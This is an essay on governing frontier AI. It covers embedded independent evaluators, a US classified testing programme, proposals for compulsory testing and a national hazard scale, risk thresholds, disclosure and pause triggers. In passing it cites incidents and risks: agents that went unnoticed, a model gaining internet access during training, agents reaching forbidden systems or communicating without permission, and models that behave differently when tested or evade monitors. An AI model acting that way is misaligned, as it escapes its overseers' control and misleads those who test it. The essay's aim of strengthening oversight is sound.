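Letting outsiders watch the work is one remedy for a developer's conflict of interest. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

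In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

This kind of access could uncover problems that testing a finished model would miss. Before the Hugging Face incident, the important evidence was in alerts, outage records and conversations between agents. Someone working inside OpenAI might have connected these, but only if the agreed scope of their work included all three. An assessor whose job is to study a model's reasoning may have no right to ask how securely the company isolates its test computers.

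A short redaction can also hide important information. If a report says that agents went unnoticed "for [redacted] hours", the missing number could be two or 200. Even when assessors can't publish the full text, they should be able to say whether it would lead readers to a different conclusion.

Comparing METR's staff to bank examiners overstates their independence. A bank can't choose its examiners or end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. METR also works with OpenAI, so it can compare the two companies, but anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both.

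### The US testing programme

Governments can assess models without an invitation, but so far the US programme is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 told a few national security agencies to build classified tests of models' skill at cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model meeting a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks developers in the programme for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

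Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody outside the government can catch mistakes. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Early access might help a hospital group repair flaws before criminals find them, but the group couldn't find out whether it qualifies.

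The federation wants government-funded research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, to check the tests, and it wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but they work with the agencies whose tests they would be checking, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

The programme keeps more than its test questions secret. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The order's tests are also narrow, so a model that is dangerously skilled in biology but only ordinary at hacking might not count as a covered model.

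Anthropic's experience makes the programme look less voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, in June. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension under export controls, citing national security. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

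The government may have had good reasons for suspending the models, but without a public standard for how dangerous a model must be before it is suspended, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was too strict, too lenient or about right. Export controls are also an awkward way to prevent misuse, because they restrict foreigners' access to American technology, and a criminal who uses a coding model to attack an American hospital may well be American.

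Anthropic itself had recently proposed that governments be able to block dangerous AI deployments. Constantin (2026) reported on the proposal in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, two days before Anthropic had to withdraw its models. Such a power still needs rules on what evidence justifies using it and who can review the decision.

### Calls for compulsory testing

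By December, Microsoft was asking for legally required tests. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends three layers of assessment: by the developer, by qualified outsiders and, for the most serious risks, by the government. The government tests would be compulsory before release for the most advanced models. Microsoft argues that these models may have new abilities, that people understand their risks less well, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. It also wants a debate about whether the most dangerous capabilities should be off-limits.

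The argument about sensitive data is strong, because no developer can find out by itself which groups are planning to attack a payment system. But a test before release would come too late for some dangers. OpenAI might never have had to submit the unreleased research model behind most of the July incident for testing.

Some other proposals start earlier. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report by British MPs, has separate headings for evidence before release and for controls on training, internal deployment and containment, and it discusses a power to stop dangerous activities. In the US, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) describes a proposal for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, and *Cantwell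 Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) presents the plan as a guide for legislation and executive action.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. Companies may prefer one set of national tests to many different demands from states and customers, so their support for testing doesn't show that they would accept a strict standard. They would probably disagree most about what happens when a model fails.

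### A national hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, calls for a common scale of danger. NIST and the Department of Energy's national laboratories would set the levels together with defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

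This mix of agencies makes sense because each knows about a different part of the risk. Health agencies understand which biological work is hardest, intelligence agencies study the people who might attempt it, and NIST has experience writing standards that companies can follow. But six months is a short time, given that the British AI Security Institute spent five months building a single simulated network for its cyber tests. The agencies could probably publish broad definitions by the deadline, but reliable tests for every level would take longer.

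Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to the models and facilities, and would review safeguards during development. This improves on testing at release because it would cover research models that a company never plans to sell. The examiners would deal only with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

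That boundary may be hard to maintain, since delaying a release for national security reasons is also a business decision. The proposal does not specify whether examiners could stop a training run themselves or would have to ask someone else. Their authority to do so could matter within minutes in an incident like the one in September, when a model gained internet access during training.

The third part of the proposal would require a documented risk assessment and independent tests before AI is used in high-risk military and intelligence missions. This would go much further than the Pentagon's own risk guide, which is voluntary. Contractors would have to report known risks, the limits of their tests and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented their systems could be liable for the resulting harm.

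This remedy doesn't fully address the problem the proposal describes. According to the proposal, existing legal protections can shield AI companies even from responsibility for risks they should have foreseen. But the new penalties would require knowledge, recklessness or misrepresentation. Suppose the developer of the convoy-planning assistant carelessly fails to test it with old maps, and it sends soldiers down a mined road. The developer might escape the penalties because it never looked for the flaw and so hid nothing. The required independent tests would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The penalties also apply only to defence AI, so they would not help a hospital attacked by criminals.

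### Are models like plutonium or pathogens?

The proposal models its scale on the hazard categories for American nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Both systems require stricter safeguards for greater danger and use a common scale across organisations, an approach that could also be used for frontier AI.

The comparison with nuclear facilities is weakest on measurement. A nuclear facility's hazard category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds and how far the harm could spread if the material escaped. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a second inspector should get nearly the same result. A model's measured skill, however, depends on the tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow. Better software around the model could raise its hazard level overnight without any change to the model itself.

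Unlike plutonium, a model might also behave differently during an inspection if it recognises the test, which makes loss of control the hardest of the three dangers to put on a scale. For cyberattacks, a set of simulated networks of increasing difficulty could provide fairly clear levels. For loss of control, the agencies might have to rely on the kind of evidence that Meta looks for, such as signs that a model can evade its monitors.

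Biosafety levels are a better guide in some ways. They run from 1 to 4 and prescribe equipment and working practices based on the task as well as the microbe. Growing large quantities of a microbe may require a higher level than testing a patient's sample for it. An AI scale could work similarly. The coding model might need level 2 safeguards when it reviews text files on an isolated computer and level 4 when it can act on the company's network.

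High-security laboratories are meant to keep pathogens in, whereas AI developers usually want to sell their models to millions of people. A risk scale for AI therefore needs rules for release as well as for containment. If a model's weights are released openly, no safeguard the developer adds later could make up for a mistake in the rating.

The agencies should rate each model separately for each danger and each main way of using it, rather than give it a single overall rating. If a model rated 4 for cyberattacks and 1 for biological weapons received an overall 4, its developer might have to pay for biological safeguards that the model doesn't need. An average of 2.5 would be worse because it could leave the cyber safeguards too weak.

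### How large is the risk, and how much is acceptable?

Even with a perfect scale, someone would still have to decide how much danger to allow. In the hospital example, the coding model raises the expected loss from $40 million to $128 million a year. Researchers can try to make that estimate more accurate, but research can't determine whether the extra $88 million is acceptable, because that also depends on how much people value the model's benefits and who receives them. The developer and its customers might gain $500 million while the hospitals and their patients bear nearly all the losses.

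Whenever companies release a model, they decide what should depend on its risk profile, even if they don't say so. Stelling and colleagues note that a company without a stated limit sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that an implicit limit is hard for others to challenge. Stating the limit would also make it obvious when the company relaxed it.

Other people have a good claim to a say in that decision, as Khlaaf and West argue. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts defining harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in British policy. Somebody would also have to choose the probability and severity at which each of the Oxford meeting's risk tiers begins.

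In practice, the two questions are hard to keep apart. Suppose a government sets a limit of $150 million a year. The best estimate for the hospitals is below the limit, but the upper estimate of $256 million is above it. If the minister sees the results before deciding which estimate counts, they can choose whichever gives the answer they want. The rule should therefore specify in advance how to treat uncertainty.

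Assessors make value judgements too. If they count only incidents with at least 50 deaths, the profile leaves out 1,000 attacks that each kill one patient. They should explain such choices to the officials and present the results in more than one way.

Under the June order, the NSA's director both chooses the threshold and decides which models exceed it. It would be better for elected officials, or a regulator answerable to them, to set the threshold, and for assessors with no stake in the release to report whether a model exceeds it. An official who wants to release a model despite a bad result would then have to defend the decision openly instead of asking for a lower risk estimate.

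### What should depend on the profile?

Microsoft recommends more outside scrutiny as risk grows. How easily people can reverse a mistake matters as well, as does who would suffer from it. For the coding model, this suggests the following division of work:

| Decision | Who should write or check the profile | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Start tests that involve network access | Developer's safety staff, with embedded assessors checking | Developer, within limits set by the regulator |
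| Allow wide internal use | Developer, with embedded assessors checking | Developer, unless the regulator objects |
| Offer a monitored service | Developer, outside testers and security agencies | Developer, with a regulator able to block release |
| Publish the weights | As for the service, with extra tests of modified copies | Regulator, because nobody can recall the weights |
| Use the model in a hospital | Hospital, building on the developer's profile | Hospital |

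The developer would still write the first draft in most cases, because an outsider who started from nothing would repeat months of work. But outsiders should choose some of the tests themselves. If they only check the developer's calculations, they may confirm the results without noticing that the tests measured the wrong thing.

This division would be excessive for most AI models. A small company whose model is far behind the frontier shouldn't have to wait for an intelligence agency to examine it. A short screening test could show whether a model needs the full process.

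Requiring a regulator's consent for open weights could also deprive researchers and small businesses of useful models that they can inspect and modify, if the regulator is slow or overcautious. The regulator should therefore have a deadline and give reasons for a refusal. It should also compare the model with those already available, since blocking a model that adds nothing to what criminals can already download would do little good.

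### Disclosure and security

A hospital reading the profile wants to know which attacks to expect, while a criminal wants to find unrepaired flaws and ways past the model's safeguards. These needs overlap less than people often assume. The hospital doesn't need instructions for an attack to prepare for one, if it knows that the model can take over well-protected networks for a few hundred dollars.

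For each major release, Meta promises to publish a report covering its tests, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. It withholds the detailed steps in its threat scenarios and explains redactions as far as it can. It also redacts trade secrets, which protects the company more than the public.

Secret tests have a clear advantage, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well or badly on them. But the standard can be public even if the questions are secret, as when schools publish the syllabus and pass mark for an exam. Similarly, the NSA could explain its threshold publicly in ordinary language and keep the tasks classified. The November proposal would require agencies to publish the hazard levels, so companies could plan their safeguards before they finished training a model.

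The full profile can go to people with a duty to protect it. EU and Californian rules already let authorities see material that the public can't. This works only if officials have the time and knowledge to read the material critically. It also leaves hospitals and banks with little information unless somebody writes a useful public version of the profile.

Most secrets in a profile don't need to last forever. Describing an unrepaired flaw is dangerous, but the same description may be harmless a year later, once most people have updated their software. Each redaction should have a review date. Otherwise, a company or agency that made a mistake can keep the evidence hidden long after it has stopped being useful to attackers.

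### Fixed triggers and case-by-case judgement

A profile has little effect if nobody knows what result would change the plan. The developer or regulator can set fixed triggers, deciding in advance that a certain test result or incident will lead to a certain action. Companies can then prepare, and it is harder for a manager to explain away a bad result the day before a launch.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a more flexible approach that US senators have considered, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This could cover dangers that nobody had thought of when Congress passed the law. For example, a fixed list drawn up in 2024 might well have omitted separate agents that start communicating with each other without permission. But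 companies would have to guess what counts as reasonable, and one secretary might accept evidence that the next would reject.

Fixed triggers can fail too. Developers can adjust a model until it scores just below the threshold, and the test may become obsolete within months. A company can also remove its own trigger when it becomes inconvenient, as the weakened promises to pause show. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. The fines make promises more serious, but they also give companies a reason to promise less or to write "may consider" instead of "will".

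False alarms are another cost. Suppose a company must pause testing whenever agents reach a forbidden system. This happens 20 times a year and each pause costs the company $2 million, or $40 million in total. If one of those pauses prevents an incident that would have caused $100 million in damage, the rule saves society a net $60 million a year. But if the company would bear only $10 million of that damage, the rule costs it a net $30 million a year. A company that considered only its own interests would drop the rule, which is a good reason for an outsider to set it.

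An automatic pause makes sense when an alert goes off, because staff may have incomplete information and only minutes to act. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for highest-priority alerts works roughly this way. Deciding when to resume requires more judgement, and there is usually time for it. Investigators can work out what happened, update the profile and consider whether the trigger worked well.

Someone outside the project should then approve the restart and record the reasons. Under a rule like this, OpenAI's staff could not have restarted their tests in July without first explaining the earlier warning signs to someone with no deadline to meet.
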